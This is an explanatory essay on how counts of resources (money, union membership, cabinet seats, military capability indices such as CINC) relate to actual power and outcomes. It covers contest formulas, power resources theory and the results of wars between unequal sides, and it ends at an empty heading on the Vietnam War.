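# Resource-Based Indicators of Power and the Gap Between Resources and Outcomes

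## What does a count of resources say about power?

Resource-based indicators of power count what people, groups or states hold, such as money, votes, members, weapons, capital or legal rights. Scholars, journalists and governments use them to judge who is strong, often before any conflict has tested that strength, but the link between what a side holds and what it gets is often weak. In 1952 Iceland, which had about 150,000 inhabitants to Britain's 50 million, pushed foreign trawlers further from its coast. The British fishing industry responded by closing its ports to Icelandic fish, and Iceland sold to the Soviet Union instead. *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (Hart, 1976) gives this as an example of a country under sanctions finding new trading partners. Britain accepted the new fishing limit in 1956.

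A resource is something a person or group holds that could help it get what it wants. A resource share is one holder's part of the total, usually given as a percentage. For example, a faction with 300 of the 1,000 delegates at a congress has a 30% share. An outcome is the end result, such as the law passed or the wage paid. Influence is how far outcomes would change if the holder wanted something different. Conversion is the set of steps by which a holder uses a resource to get the outcome it wants. In the Icelandic dispute, the resource was control of access to the British market. The port ban was an attempt to convert that resource, and it failed because Iceland found another buyer.

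Outcomes are a poor guide to influence, because people sometimes get what they want without doing anything to bring it about. Lukes and Haglund, in *Power and Luck* (2005), discuss the political philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between luck, which is the chance of getting what one wants without trying, and decisiveness, which is what trying adds to that chance. If a committee member gets the decision she wants in 90 votes out of 100, but would have got it in 88 of them had she stayed at home, her decisiveness is two percentage points. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, similarly defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs.

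Measuring influence directly requires judging what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Lukes, in the second edition of *Power: A Radical View* (2005), grants that whether an agent can bring about a given outcome is a clear question. But the answer stays fallible until the agent has actually done it, because it rests on conjectures about what would happen if some factors changed and others stayed fixed.

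### Why researchers count resources

Resources are easier to observe than power itself. A researcher can inspect bank accounts, membership rolls and statute books before a contest starts, predict the outcome, and then check the prediction. Comparison is simple because each resource is measured in the same unit for every holder. Amounts can also be added together, so the members of twenty local branches can be counted as one national total.

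The alternatives also have problems. Hart would rather measure control over events and outcomes than control over resources or other actors, because states often get results only by acting together. A member of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, could not raise its price alone without losing buyers to cheaper sellers. The political scientist Robert Dahl treated power as a relation between people, and in *The Concept of Power* (1957) he hoped to rank United States senators by their power over foreign policy and tax legislation. But a researcher who ranks senators by the votes they have won has to wait for the votes, then distinguish the senators who decided the result from those who were lucky. Lukes thinks the political scientists who equated power with success in decision-making were wrong in principle, because victories can be misleading about who has power.

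Of the three attractions of counting, the ability to add resources up is the weakest. Amounts of a single resource can be added together, but different resources can't, because there is no rate of exchange between tanks, votes and legal rights. Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) contrasts political resources with economic ones. The owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory by way of money, but a state with the means to deter a nuclear attack can't trade them for leadership of the Third World. Kitchen's *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls the idea of a single aggregate quantity of national power a "category mistake", and notes that the United States has struggled to achieve many of its foreign policy aims despite extraordinary resources in every field.

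### The vehicle fallacy

A deeper objection applies even when a single resource is counted perfectly. The philosopher Peter Morriss argued in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) that anyone who mistakes the means of power for power itself commits the "vehicle fallacy". The word "vehicle" goes back to Anthony Kenny, who in 1975 distinguished a power from its exercise and from its vehicle. Whisky, for example, has the power to make people drunk. The alcohol in it is the vehicle of that power, and the power is exercised when someone gets drunk. The power itself is distinct from both, and even an unopened bottle has it. Kenny thought that Descartes had tried to reduce powers to their vehicles and Hume to reduce them to their exercises. Lukes finds both errors in social science. Sociologists who equate power with wealth and status, and military analysts who equate it with forces and weapons,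 reduce it to its vehicle. The political scientists who equated it with success in decision-making reduced it to its exercise.

Lukes allows that a count of resources "can be a clue" to how power is distributed. This modest defence of counting is probably right. Similarly, the alcohol content on a label helps a reader judge which of two bottles is stronger, even though it doesn't measure drunkenness.

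Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, goes further and denies that there is any fallacy, provided that researchers measure resources relationally. In his view, the power of money depends on how it is distributed. A million dollars gives someone far more influence in a town where nobody else has a thousand than it does among billionaires. He therefore argues that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power, because what a resource can do depends on what others hold and how they might use it.

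A resource share does part of what Dowding asks, since it compares one holder's amount with everyone else's. It does not show how sensitive the outcome is to those amounts, which varies greatly between kinds of contest.

### How a share becomes a chance of winning

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock published a formula that makes this sensitivity explicit. For a contest between two sides it reads:

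p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here x is the amount of the resource that one side puts into the contest, y is the amount its rival puts in, and p is the first side's chance of winning. If the two sides can divide the prize, p can instead be the first side's share, as Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. The exponent m is a positive number that sets how strongly the result depends on x and y.

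If one side spends twice as much as its rival, we can set x = 2 and y = 1. If m = 2, the bigger spender's chance of winning is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. If m = 1, the chance is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%, the same as its share of total spending. If m = 0.2, the chance is about 1.15 / (1.15 + 1), or 53%, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15.

The richer side has two thirds of the resource in each of these cases, but its extra money can give it much influence or hardly any, depending on m. If it cut its spending to its rival's level, its chance of winning would fall to 50% whatever the value of m. The second half of its budget therefore adds 30 percentage points when m = 2, 17 points when m = 1 and about 3 points when m = 0.2.

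Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, explain m as a measure of noise. When m is low, chance or anything else outside the formula outweighs the effect of effort. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery with equal odds. As m grows without limit, the side that puts in more effort, however slightly, becomes certain to win.

The formula also assumes that a unit of the resource is equally effective whoever uses it. This is easy to correct by multiplying each side's term by its own coefficient, as Jia and colleagues describe, and economists have applied variants of this version to lawsuits and political campaigns. When m = 1, the contest is even if one side spends half as much as its rival but gets twice as much out of every pound. In one model of a trial that Jia and colleagues review, the party arguing for the truth gets better evidence from the same spending.

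Hirshleifer's quarrel with the formula is more basic. Tullock made success depend on the ratio of the two amounts, so a side that puts in nothing must lose everything to an opponent who puts in a penny. Hirshleifer thought this plausible only under idealised conditions, such as full information and an open field without refuges. Elsewhere he preferred to make success depend on the difference between the amounts:

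p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

In this version k has the same role as m, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. A side that spends 2 against 1 has the same share as a side that spends 200 against 100, and Tullock's formula gives them the same chance of winning. With k = 0.04, Hirshleifer's formula gives the first side a 51% chance and the second a 98% chance. If Hirshleifer's formula is right for a given contest, even an accurate share is the wrong summary of the resources.

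Data mostly can't settle the matter. Jia and colleagues compare the ratio formula with two alternatives based on differences and report that the models are practically indistinguishable on real results, although their theoretical implications differ widely. They add that researchers seldom observe effort itself and have to use proxies such as troop numbers, which leave out factors like morale. Since no table gives m for an election or a strike, the formula is best used to state what a share of resources leaves undetermined about the outcome.

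### Why resources and outcomes come apart

The x in Tullock's formula is what a side commits to the contest, whereas a resource count usually records what it holds. A side that holds 100 against a rival's 50 but brings only 40 to bear has, with m = 1 and the rival fully committed, a 44% chance of winning. There are five common reasons for a gap between resources held and outcomes won:

- The holder does not control the resource, as when an heir owns an estate that trustees run.
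- The holders do not act together, as when ten thousand tenants have more money between them than their landlord and never pool it.
- They see no need to use the resource, because things are already going the way they want.
- The other side answers, as when a company doubles its legal team and its opponent does the same.
- The resource does not suit the contest: nuclear bombers could deter an attack on the United States but, in Baldwin's example, could not rescue the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship that North Korea seized in 1968.

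These reasons differ in what they imply about influence. An heir whose trustees ignore her has wealth on paper but no influence over the estate. Someone who leaves a resource unused because he is satisfied with the outcome may have a great deal of influence, since the outcome would change if he began to want something else. In his case, a count of resources may be a better guide to influence than the record of who fought and won. This fits Kenny's account of human powers, in which people can exercise most of their powers at will and can have such a power without using it.

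Baldwin divided the usual explanations of gaps between resources and outcomes into two kinds. In the first, the holder failed to convert the resources into power through lack of skill, will or unity, and so "had the cards but played them poorly". In the second, the analyst counted the wrong thing, and the holder "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". The count is more at fault under the second explanation, which Baldwin preferred. He argued that the usefulness of a resource varies so widely between situations that an asset in one can be a liability in another. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose. The first explanation can also become impossible to test, because if every defeat of the better-endowed side counts as a failure of will, no result could show that the resource count was mistaken.

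Baldwin proposed specifying who is trying to get whom to do what before counting resources. An architect can't say whether he has enough material until he knows whether he is building a birdhouse or a cathedral. A separate count for every conceivable contest would be endless work, but Baldwin, borrowing from Harold and Margaret Sprout, argued that most of these contests are too remote to consider and that only a fairly small core remains.

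Checking a few hundred contests to see whether the side with more resources tends to win, without a theory, can mislead because of the selection effect, a misleading correlation that arises when resources go where winning, or losing, is already likely. Jia and colleagues give the example of professional basketball, where effort surely helps. A team certain of first place in its division may ease off, and a coach whose team is far ahead may rest the best players. Effort then looks less useful than it is, because low effort goes with a strong position. But a team with no hope of reaching the play-offs may also ease off, and this links low effort to a weak position and makes effort look more useful than it is.

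Jia excluded from his estimates all games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, and all regular-season games after 31 March. Another remedy is to find a variable that affects the result only by changing the resources committed, as economists who study conflict have tried to do with rainfall. Such variables are rare, and without one, a raw correlation between resources and victories is hard to interpret, whether it is strong or weak.

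### Three tests of an indicator

How much the gap between resources and outcomes matters depends on what the indicator is for. Some users may only need it to rank holders correctly, so that those with a higher count have more influence. A forecaster wants it to predict individual outcomes. Someone tracking a society over many years needs it to change when influence changes.

Ranking actors by power is relatively easy when the outcome in question is fixed, but it becomes surprisingly difficult when several outcomes are involved. Lukes imagines two government ministers, one who can push through a single policy and another who can win on several different issues. Judging which is more powerful overall requires deciding how much each issue matters, and Lukes holds that this unavoidably involves value judgements. A judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who cannot, but counting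 their rulings would not show this.

An indicator can rank two sides correctly and still predict outcomes poorly. With m = 0.2, a side that spends twice as much as its opponent is the favourite in every contest but still loses about 47 in 100.

A side's share of spending can rank it wrongly against a rival and still move in the right direction when its chance of winning changes. Suppose that m = 1 and that a poorer rival gets four times as much out of each unit. A side that spends 2 against the rival's 1 has the larger share but only a 33% chance of winning. If it doubles its spending, its chance rises to 50%, and its share rises too. The share can also rank the sides correctly but miss a change, and this failure is harder to notice. Suppose instead that both sides get the same out of each unit, and a change in the rules lowers m from 2 to 0.2. If they go on spending 2 and 1, the richer side's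 chance of winning falls from 80% to about 53%, but its share stays at two thirds.

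## Do stronger unions win more for workers?

According to power resources theory, some rich democracies have less inequality and larger welfare states than others because their workers organised more effectively. The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi, the American political scientist John Stephens and the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen developed the theory from the late 1970s onwards. Researchers have tested it mostly by counting union members and left-wing cabinet seats. The results suggest that stronger labour movements win more on average, but it is less clear how well these counts measure a movement's strength, or where that strength comes from.

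### Capital, labour and organisation

Korpi defined a power resource as anything that enables one actor to reward or punish another. Employers can offer jobs and take them away, and workers can withhold their labour. In *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, Korpi (2006) argues that the two sides are unequal because owners can transfer capital to someone else, but workers cannot transfer their capacity to work. Capital can therefore become concentrated among a few owners, while labour power stays spread across millions of people. An owner can decide alone to close a factory, but one of its thousand workers gains little by threatening to leave, so workers can offset the power of capital only by acting together.

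Employers depend less on organisation than workers do. Refslund and Arnholtz (2022), in *Power resource theory revisited*, note that even employers who organise may want some firms to stay unorganised, because competition from those firms limits what unions can demand.

The theory extends from wages to the welfare state because the people most exposed to unemployment, illness and poverty tend to have the least money to cope with them. Employers and the well-off prefer to deal with such risks in the market, where capital counts most. Employees with little capital have reason to deal with them through politics, where they can vote for pensions and sick pay as legal rights. Unions and left parties usually need allies to achieve this, and Esping-Andersen stressed such coalitions. In Sweden, for example, the Social Democratic government formed in 1932 relied on support from the Agrarian Party.

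Korpi assumed that capital was stronger than labour in every capitalist democracy and that organisation could only reduce labour's disadvantage, by an amount that varied between countries and over time. He also thought that both sides could gain. In his account of post-war Sweden, wage earners gained full employment and business gained good conditions for investment.

### Why strong unions may rarely strike

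Counting strikes is a poor way to measure union power, even if that power comes from the threat of a strike. Korpi's *Power Resources Approach vs. Action and Conflict* (1985) explains why. Fighting uses up resources, and so does staying ready to fight. A side that expects to lose will usually avoid the conflict, so the balance of resources can shape the result without anyone using them in a fight.

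Suppose a union and an employer both expect a strike to end in a 4% pay rise and to cost each side the equivalent of 1% of pay. The workers would gain 3% overall and the employer would lose 5%, so both prefer any rise between 3% and 5% to a strike. If both instead expect a strike to win nothing, the workers stay at work and get little or nothing. Neither case leads to a strike, but the first union wins a rise of at least 3%. On this reasoning, strikes happen mainly when the two sides disagree about who would win.

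Korpi's earlier account of mobilisation, which means getting the many holders of a resource to use it together for one purpose, supports the same conclusion. Refslund and Arnholtz report that he treated mobilisation as the product of the expected chance of success and the desire for change. In an invented example, a weak union with a 10% chance of success and a desire for change of 9 on a ten-point scale scores 0.9. A middling union with a 50% chance and a desire of 6 scores 3. A strong union that has already won most of what its members want might have a 90% chance but a desire of only 1, so it also scores 0.9. A low number of strikes may therefore indicate either strong unions or weak ones.

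This makes the theory hard to refute from strike records alone, since a quiet decade fits either reading. A better test is to see what happened to conflict after the balance of power changed. Until the early 1930s, Sweden lost more working days to strikes and lockouts, relative to its labour force, than any other country. After 1932, the Social Democrats came to look like a long-term government. Korpi argues that conflict then moved from the labour market into politics, and Sweden became known for industrial peace after the war. He finds the same change from high pre-war to low post-war conflict only in Norway and Austria, the only other countries where social democrats established themselves in cabinet for the long term in the post-war decades.

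Three countries are a small sample, and Korpi grants that labor conflict in Sweden was already fairly low just before 1932, partly because of the Depression. Still, Swedish unions don't appear to have given up, because strikes became rare while the unions' allies held office and expanded social rights.

The peace also depended on resources that both sides still held. In 1976 LO, the confederation of manual workers' unions, proposed union-controlled funds that would buy shares in private companies. Relations worsened sharply, and in 1980 the employers' confederation locked out workers for a week, in one of the largest industrial conflicts in history relative to the size of the labour force. The lockout failed under pressure from a centre-right cabinet. The quiet of the 1950s had not meant that the two sides were unable to fight.

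### How researchers count labour's strength

The most common indicator is union density, the percentage of employees who belong to a union. The result depends on who counts as a member. If unions have 1.2 million members, of whom 200,000 are retired, and the country has 5 million employees, density is 24% with the retired members and 20% without them.

Researchers measure political strength by the left's share of cabinet seats, weighted by how long each cabinet lasted. If left parties held every seat for two years, half the seats for the next two and none for the following four, their share over the eight years would be (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 8, or 37.5%. Korpi also measures the left's longest continuous period in cabinet as a percentage of the years studied, ignoring absences of up to two calendar years. He expects long tenure to matter because some political bargains pay off only later, and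 a party that may soon lose office cannot credibly promise its side of them. His figures for 1945–90 include these countries:

| Country | Left's average vote (%) | Left's share of cabinet seats (%) | Left's longest period in cabinet (% of years) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sweden | 51 | 82 | 70 |
| Norway | 49 | 74 | 46 |
| Australia | 47 | 34 | 17 |
| New Zealand | 45 | 38 | 15 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |

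The left won almost the same share of the vote in Norway and Australia, but more than twice as large a share of cabinet seats in Norway. Korpi attributes such differences largely to electoral systems. Norway had proportional representation, while Australia's majoritarian system helped centre-right parties dominate its cabinets. Cabinet share is therefore partly an outcome, since it depends on what a movement obtained from its votes as well as how many it had. It is probably a better predictor of legislation than vote share, but a less pure measure of resources.

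The third usual indicator is the centralisation of wage bargaining. Researchers give a country a low score if unions and employers negotiate company by company, a higher one if they negotiate for whole industries, and the highest if they negotiate for the whole economy. Many treat a move towards company bargaining as a loss of union power. Refslund and Arnholtz argue that it isn't always one. In the Nordic countries, bargaining moved closer to the workplace without letting employers do as they liked, because unions were still present in the workplace.

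Refslund and Arnholtz make a similar complaint about density, which they call important but crude. A member who would never strike counts as much as one who would. A union of crane drivers who can stop a port counts the same as an equally large union of workers whom the employer could replace in a week. They list five kinds of resource: a position from which workers can disrupt production, organisation, favourable laws and institutions, persuasive ideas, and allies. Density measures only part of organisation and none of the other four. It also leaves out employers, although the theory concerns the balance between the two sides. In Tullock's contest formula, density is at best a rough measure of the union's x and does not measure the employer's y.

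### What the cross-country comparisons found

Prytz (2024), in *Working Class Power*, analysed 22 OECD countries and found that higher union density, though a crude measure of power, raises the wage share, the part of national income that goes to wages rather than profits. The effect was strongest where the law set no minimum wage. This would make sense if a legal minimum secures some of the pay that low-paid employees would otherwise need a union to win. The effect of collective bargaining was less clear, and for workers with medium skills, bargaining and a statutory minimum wage partly weakened each other's effects.

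Countries differ in many ways that could affect both union density and wages, so this kind of comparison can't establish how much a union movement would gain by recruiting more members. The finding also covers workers as a whole, and a national density figure doesn't show shifts in power between groups of workers. Prytz concludes that in Sweden, professionals and other white-collar employees gained bargaining power while blue-collar workers lost it.

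The main dispute about the welfare state in the 1990s was whether labour's strength still mattered once expansion had ended. According to the "new politics" view, pensioners, patients and other beneficiaries had become powerful groups that could largely protect their benefits without strong unions or left parties. Korpi and Palme (2003), in *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization*, tested this with data on 18 countries from 1975 to 1995. They measured cuts in people's social rights rather than in total spending, which can rise even when each person's benefit is cut. For example, if the unemployment benefit falls from 80% to 70% of wages while the number of claimants doubles, spending rises by 75%.

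With this measure, Korpi and Palme found that the long growth of social rights had turned into decline and that several countries had made significant cuts. They also found that which parties governed still made a difference after accounting for economic conditions, globalisation and constitutional veto points (stages at which opponents can block a law). This supports the theory's claim about parties, but it is weaker evidence about unions, because a left party can hold office in a country where few workers are union members.

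Studies of income redistribution need similar care over what they measure. In *Distribution and Redistribution in Postindustrial Democracies*, Bradley, Huber and colleagues (2003) examined how politics and other factors affect the shares of income that different social strata receive. Comparing inequality before and after taxes and benefits can overstate redistribution in countries with generous state pensions, because many retired people there have little other income and so look extremely poor before benefits. In the working paper for the study, Moller, Nielsen and colleagues recalculated incomes from household survey data to remove this distortion. Without such a correction, the number of union members might appear to predict redistribution between classes when it actually predicted the size of the pension system.

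### Members and coverage in France

France shows most clearly that union density is a poor guide to bargaining coverage, the percentage of employees whose pay and conditions come under a collective agreement. Roughly one French employee in ten belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover more than nine in ten. In the United States, membership is also about one in ten, but agreements cover only slightly more workers than that.

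The law is the main reason union agreements in France cover many more workers than belong to unions. French unions and employers' associations negotiate agreements for whole industries. An employer whose association signs an agreement must apply it to all employees, whether or not they are union members. The labour minister can then extend the agreement by decree to every other employer in the industry. In the United States, a union normally has to win majority support in a particular workplace or group of employees before it can bargain there. The resulting agreement also covers non-members in that group, but no general procedure extends it to other firms, so coverage stays close to membership.

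Extension removes the competition from outside firms that Refslund and Arnholtz describe, since a firm can no longer undercut the agreed wage by refusing to sign. It also gives workers less reason to join a union, because they can free ride, getting the agreed wage without paying dues. Extension therefore widens the coverage of French agreements and is also part of the reason French union density is low.

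Coverage measures how many people an agreement reaches, not how good its terms are, so it would be a mistake to use it in place of density and rank French unions among the strongest in the world. An industry agreement that sets pay barely above the legal minimum counts as much as one that sets it at twice the minimum. French unions do have resources that a membership count misses, notably the votes of non-members in workplace elections, which help determine which unions may sign agreements. But part of their reach depends on the state, which could stop extending agreements. Refslund and Arnholtz warn that unions take a serious risk when they rely on institutions and let their other resources run down.

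### Did employers want the welfare state?

The political scientist Peter Swenson challenged the theory by arguing, from the history of Sweden and the United States, that employers had supported major parts of the welfare state, often in alliance with workers in their own industries. If employers were more favourable to social policy in countries where labour was strong, the correlation between union strength and welfare might not be evidence that labour had defeated capital. Swenson explained Sweden's industrial peace similarly, arguing that exporting employers and Social Democrats had brought it about by joining forces against highly paid construction workers.

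Peter Hall and David Soskice, who founded the "varieties of capitalism" school, argued that some firms have an interest in generous unemployment insurance. These firms need skills that are useless elsewhere, and workers hesitate to learn them without protection against losing their jobs.

Korpi replied by distinguishing protagonists, who propose a reform, from consenters, who accept it later, and antagonists, who keep opposing it. Employers who accept a pension law after losing three elections may do so only because they can no longer block it. He pointed out that Swenson himself found that employers in both countries had rarely initiated reforms. Isabela Mares, whose study of France and Germany was also a main support for the employer-centred view, likewise concluded that employers had not set the agenda.

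The order in which countries introduced social insurance also supports Korpi's account. If employers had led the way to protect specialised skills, unemployment insurance should have come early. Korpi expected it to come late, because workers with an income to fall back on can hold out for higher wages. He ranked the first accident, sickness and unemployment insurance laws by date in each of a set of European countries. Accident insurance had an average rank of 1.2, sickness insurance 2.2 and unemployment insurance 2.8, and unemployment insurance did not come first in any of these countries.

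Employers can appear to consent to social reforms they fought, as Swedish archives show. Swenson wrote that Swedish employers had largely withdrawn from party politics in the 1930s, but Korpi cites historians who found that from 1933 to 1953 the heads of the five largest multinational companies ran a private club that tried to bring down the Social Democratic government. A wider circle of business leaders, formed in 1942, secretly passed money from the employers' strike and lockout funds to the Conservatives and Liberals. In the 1950s employers openly fought a supplementary pension, which passed by one vote in 1959. The Conservatives promised to dismantle it and lost heavily in 1960, and the parties then stopped fighting over social reform for about twenty years. Someone who looked only at those twenty years might conclude that employers had never objected.

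Korpi's evidence is convincing on what employers wanted, but it doesn't fully establish how much influence they had. A group that never proposes a reform may still be able to block or rewrite it. The 1959 vote suggests Swedish employers couldn't block everything. Where they consented, labour's strength may explain why a reform was considered, and employers' power may explain the form in which it passed.

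### Do friendly institutions create strong unions?

Unions may also be strong because the state has made them so. Korpi's own account is compatible with this, since he finds that proportional elections favour left parties. A correlation between left cabinets and generous benefits could then be partly due to the electoral system. Refslund and Arnholtz criticise him for treating institutions as little more than a reflection of the current balance of power. They argue that a bargaining system or a labour law can outlast the balance of power that produced it and then become a resource itself.

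In Sweden, unions run the unemployment insurance funds, an arrangement known as the Ghent system, which gives workers a practical reason to join. In 2007 and 2008 the government raised the insurance fees and abolished a tax deduction, and union density fell markedly. Prytz attributes the fall partly to these changes and partly to growing numbers of young and temporary employees. The changes had the greatest effect on the most exposed groups of workers. Swedish attitudes to wage negotiation, meanwhile, stayed stable in surveys from 1997 to 2018.

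Defenders of the theory can answer that labour movements won many of these institutions in the first place. The two claims can both be true, since a strong movement can obtain a favourable law that brings in members, who then make the movement stronger. But this makes the effect of membership hard to isolate, because high union density may be a cause of past victories, a result of them, or both.

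A reform that raises the cost of joining a union can help show whether lower density reduces wages, much as economists have tried to use rainfall in studies of conflict. This works only if the reform affects wages solely through union membership, and the Swedish reform may not meet that condition. It made unemployment insurance more expensive, which may also have led some workers to go without it, and uninsured workers have less bargaining power over pay whether or not they belong to a union.

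## Do indices of national strength predict who wins wars?

War is in some ways an easier test for resource counts than wage bargaining. A government can tax and conscript, so it has less trouble using its resources than a union, which has to persuade thousands of members to strike together. Many wars also have a recognisable winner. Even so, the index that researchers use most often predicts the results of military disputes hardly better than guessing. Other measures do better, but they still leave many defeats of much stronger states unexplained.

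### How CINC works

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) is the clearest example of a power indicator built entirely from resource shares. Researchers assembled its first data in the 1960s, for the major powers only, and the index now covers every state from 1816 to 2022. The current edition, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, has two demographic components (total and urban population), two industrial components (energy use and iron and steel production) and two military components (spending and personnel). For each component, the compilers divide a state's amount by the total for all states in that year. A state's CINC score is the average of its six shares.

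Russia's score for 2000 was about 0.05, or 5% of the world's capabilities. Russia had roughly 2.4% of the world's population and made about 7% of its steel. Its 1,004,000 military personnel were nearly 5% of a world total of about 21 million. The score is the average of six shares, which therefore add up to about 30%, so energy, urban population and military spending must have contributed about 16 percentage points in total.

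An earlier version of the data listed Russia as having 15.2 million military personnel because of a typing error. That figure raises the world total to about 35 million and Russia's share of it to about 43%. The error adds 38 points to one of the shares averaged in the CINC score, and therefore about 6 points to the average, which is why Russia's score came out at 0.11. Correlates of War corrected the entry in the next release. An error that doubles a country's score is easy to spot, but smaller ones may not be, and the project warns that data quality varies greatly between states and years.

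The weights in the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) are a more serious problem than typing errors. Each of the six components counts for one sixth of the score throughout 1816 to 2022, and these weights are not based on evidence about which resources helped states win wars. Total and urban population together make up a third of the index, which favours populous countries. By 2000, CINC ranked China above the United States, although the United States spent far more on its armed forces. A state's score can also fall when a newly independent country enters the data, even if the state's own resources have not changed.

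### Learning the weights from past disputes

To compare two states, researchers usually divide one state's CINC score by the sum of both. If the scores are 0.04 and 0.01, this "capability ratio" is 80% for the stronger state. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Carroll and Kenkel tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, which include threats and limited clashes as well as wars. They found that it predicts them barely better than random guessing.

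They then used machine learning to build a replacement from the same data. The algorithms searched for the combinations of components that best predicted how past disputes had ended, rather than fixing every weight at one sixth. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) scores estimate how likely each side is to win and how likely a stalemate is. Carroll and Kenkel report that these scores predict outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio.

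This shows that the six counts contain a good deal of information that CINC loses by averaging them. For example, steel output might matter greatly in one century and little in another, or a large army might help only a state that can afford to equip it. An equal-weight average misses both effects. But "an order of magnitude better" is relative to a very low base. If the capability ratio reduced the error from guessing by 2%, a measure ten times as good would reduce it by 20%, leaving 80% of the error.

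The choice of measure also affects research on what causes conflict. Many studies include the capability ratio only to control for power. When Carroll and Kenkel substituted DOE scores in 18 such analyses, the models usually fitted better, both on the data used to estimate them and on data held back for testing. They also repeated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues with the new scores and found, contrary to the original, that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had most of the power, because such a state has both a reason to demand more and the means to fight for it.

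Both measures are subject to a selection effect. A government that expects to lose may concede before a dispute begins, so the disputes that do occur leave out many of the cases in which superior resources worked best. If weaker states concede in advance, capability can give a state a great deal of influence even when it correlates only weakly with victory.

### Allowing for the cost of a large population

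The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the main fault of these indices is that they count gross resources, such as population and GDP. A large population is expensive to feed, police and defend, and a country can use only what remains after these costs against other states. Beckley therefore proposes measuring net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities. Since no one has full accounts of either covering the past two centuries, he approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head.

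Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, fits the record of nineteenth-century China and Britain much better than GDP alone. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1870 China's GDP was about 1.9 times Britain's, but Britain's output per head was about six times China's. Beckley's measure therefore rates Britain as a little over three times as strong as China, which Britain had already defeated in two wars by then. Beckley also tested the measure on other great-power rivalries and on the winners and losers of disputes and wars, and found that it did better than either GDP or CINC.

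The formula is still a rough substitute for subtracting actual costs. It equals GDP squared divided by population, and there is no theoretical reason for the exponent to be exactly two. A country of 5 million people ties with one of 500 million if it is ten times as rich per head. A tie may be plausible in a contest of financial sanctions, but it is hardly plausible in a long land war.

Wealth per head may also explain advantages that other scholars have credited to political systems or culture. In earlier work reported by The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Beckley found that democracy and Western culture did not explain differences in military power once he held GDP per head constant. Democracy even seemed to weaken countries. He argued that an undeveloped state can spend heavily on its army and still lack the technology, infrastructure and skilled people to use it well. Beckley suggested that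 the obvious counterexample, the American defeat in Vietnam, was an exception. His formula makes that defeat harder to explain than CINC does, because it increases the advantage of the richer side.

### When the much stronger side loses

Vietnam is less exceptional among wars between very unequal opponents. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), examined about 200 such wars since 1800. He multiplied each side's armed forces by its population, then halved the stronger side's figure because large powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the stronger side's figure was still at least five times its opponent's. The stronger side won about 70% of these wars overall, but its success rate fell steadily, from about 88% in wars that began between 1800 and 1849 to 80% in the next half-century, 65% between 1900 and 1949, and slightly less than half since 1950.

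All these wars met the same threshold of inequality, so a resource count would have clearly favoured the stronger side in every period. In Tullock's contest formula, the decline looks like a fall in m to almost zero. The count ranked the sides roughly correctly in 1820 but was nearly useless by 1970, and the count alone would not have revealed this change.

Arreguín-Toft attributed much of the change to strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, for example with regular armies in open battle, the stronger side won about three quarters of the time. When their approaches differed, for example when a strong army attacked conventionally and the weaker side answered with guerrilla war, the weaker side won more than 60% of the time. Guerrillas avoid the battles in which a large army has the advantage, and they gain from delay. Weaker sides used guerrilla strategies more often after 1945.

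The decline may have other causes too. The Soviet Union and the United States armed many weaker sides during the Cold War, and a count of the combatants' own forces leaves out that help. States may also have become less willing to start easy wars of conquest. The stronger side would then win a smaller share of wars, even if strength mattered as much as before in any given war.

Stephen Biddle reached a similar conclusion about battles between regular armies. In *Military Power* (2004), he found that standard measures of material superiority did little better than a coin toss at predicting victory. He argued that they left out how armies used their forces. He wrote that since about 1917, an army has been able to survive modern firepower only by spreading out, using cover, and coordinating infantry, armour and artillery in small units. A defender also needs depth and reserves.

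Biddle supported this with statistical tests, simulations and studies of particular battles. In March 1918, German troops using these methods broke through British trench lines of a kind that had held back attackers for three years. In July 1944, during Operation Goodwood, British forces had control of the air and far more tanks than the Germans, but sent their armour forward with too little infantry. They lost hundreds of tanks and failed to break through. Material strength mattered more over a whole war than in either battle. The German breakthrough exhausted the German army, which could not replace its losses, and Germany was defeated by November.

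### Explanation or excuse?

States that seem powerful repeatedly fail to get their way against states that seem weak, which Baldwin called the "paradox of unrealized power." In his view, a resource's usefulness depends on the purpose and the opponent, so the paradox disappears once the analyst specifies both.

One objection is that this makes the theory impossible to refute. Whenever the stronger side loses, Baldwin's defenders can say that its resources did not suit the contest, just as his opponents can always blame a lack of will. Tellis's argument in *Assessing National Power in Asia* carries the same risk. He regards material power as necessary but not sufficient for success, and argues that "national performance", which includes relations between state and society and the capacity for rational strategy, determines whether a country can convert its material resources into power. If analysts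 judge national performance only after a war, they can attribute any defeat to poor performance.

Baldwin's answer therefore explains an outcome only if an analyst applies it beforehand, specifying the contest and which resources will count, so that the prediction can fail. DOE scores are an example because researchers can check them against disputes outside the algorithms' training data, but they apply to only one class of contest. The Vietnam War allows a more detailed test.

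### The Vietnam War

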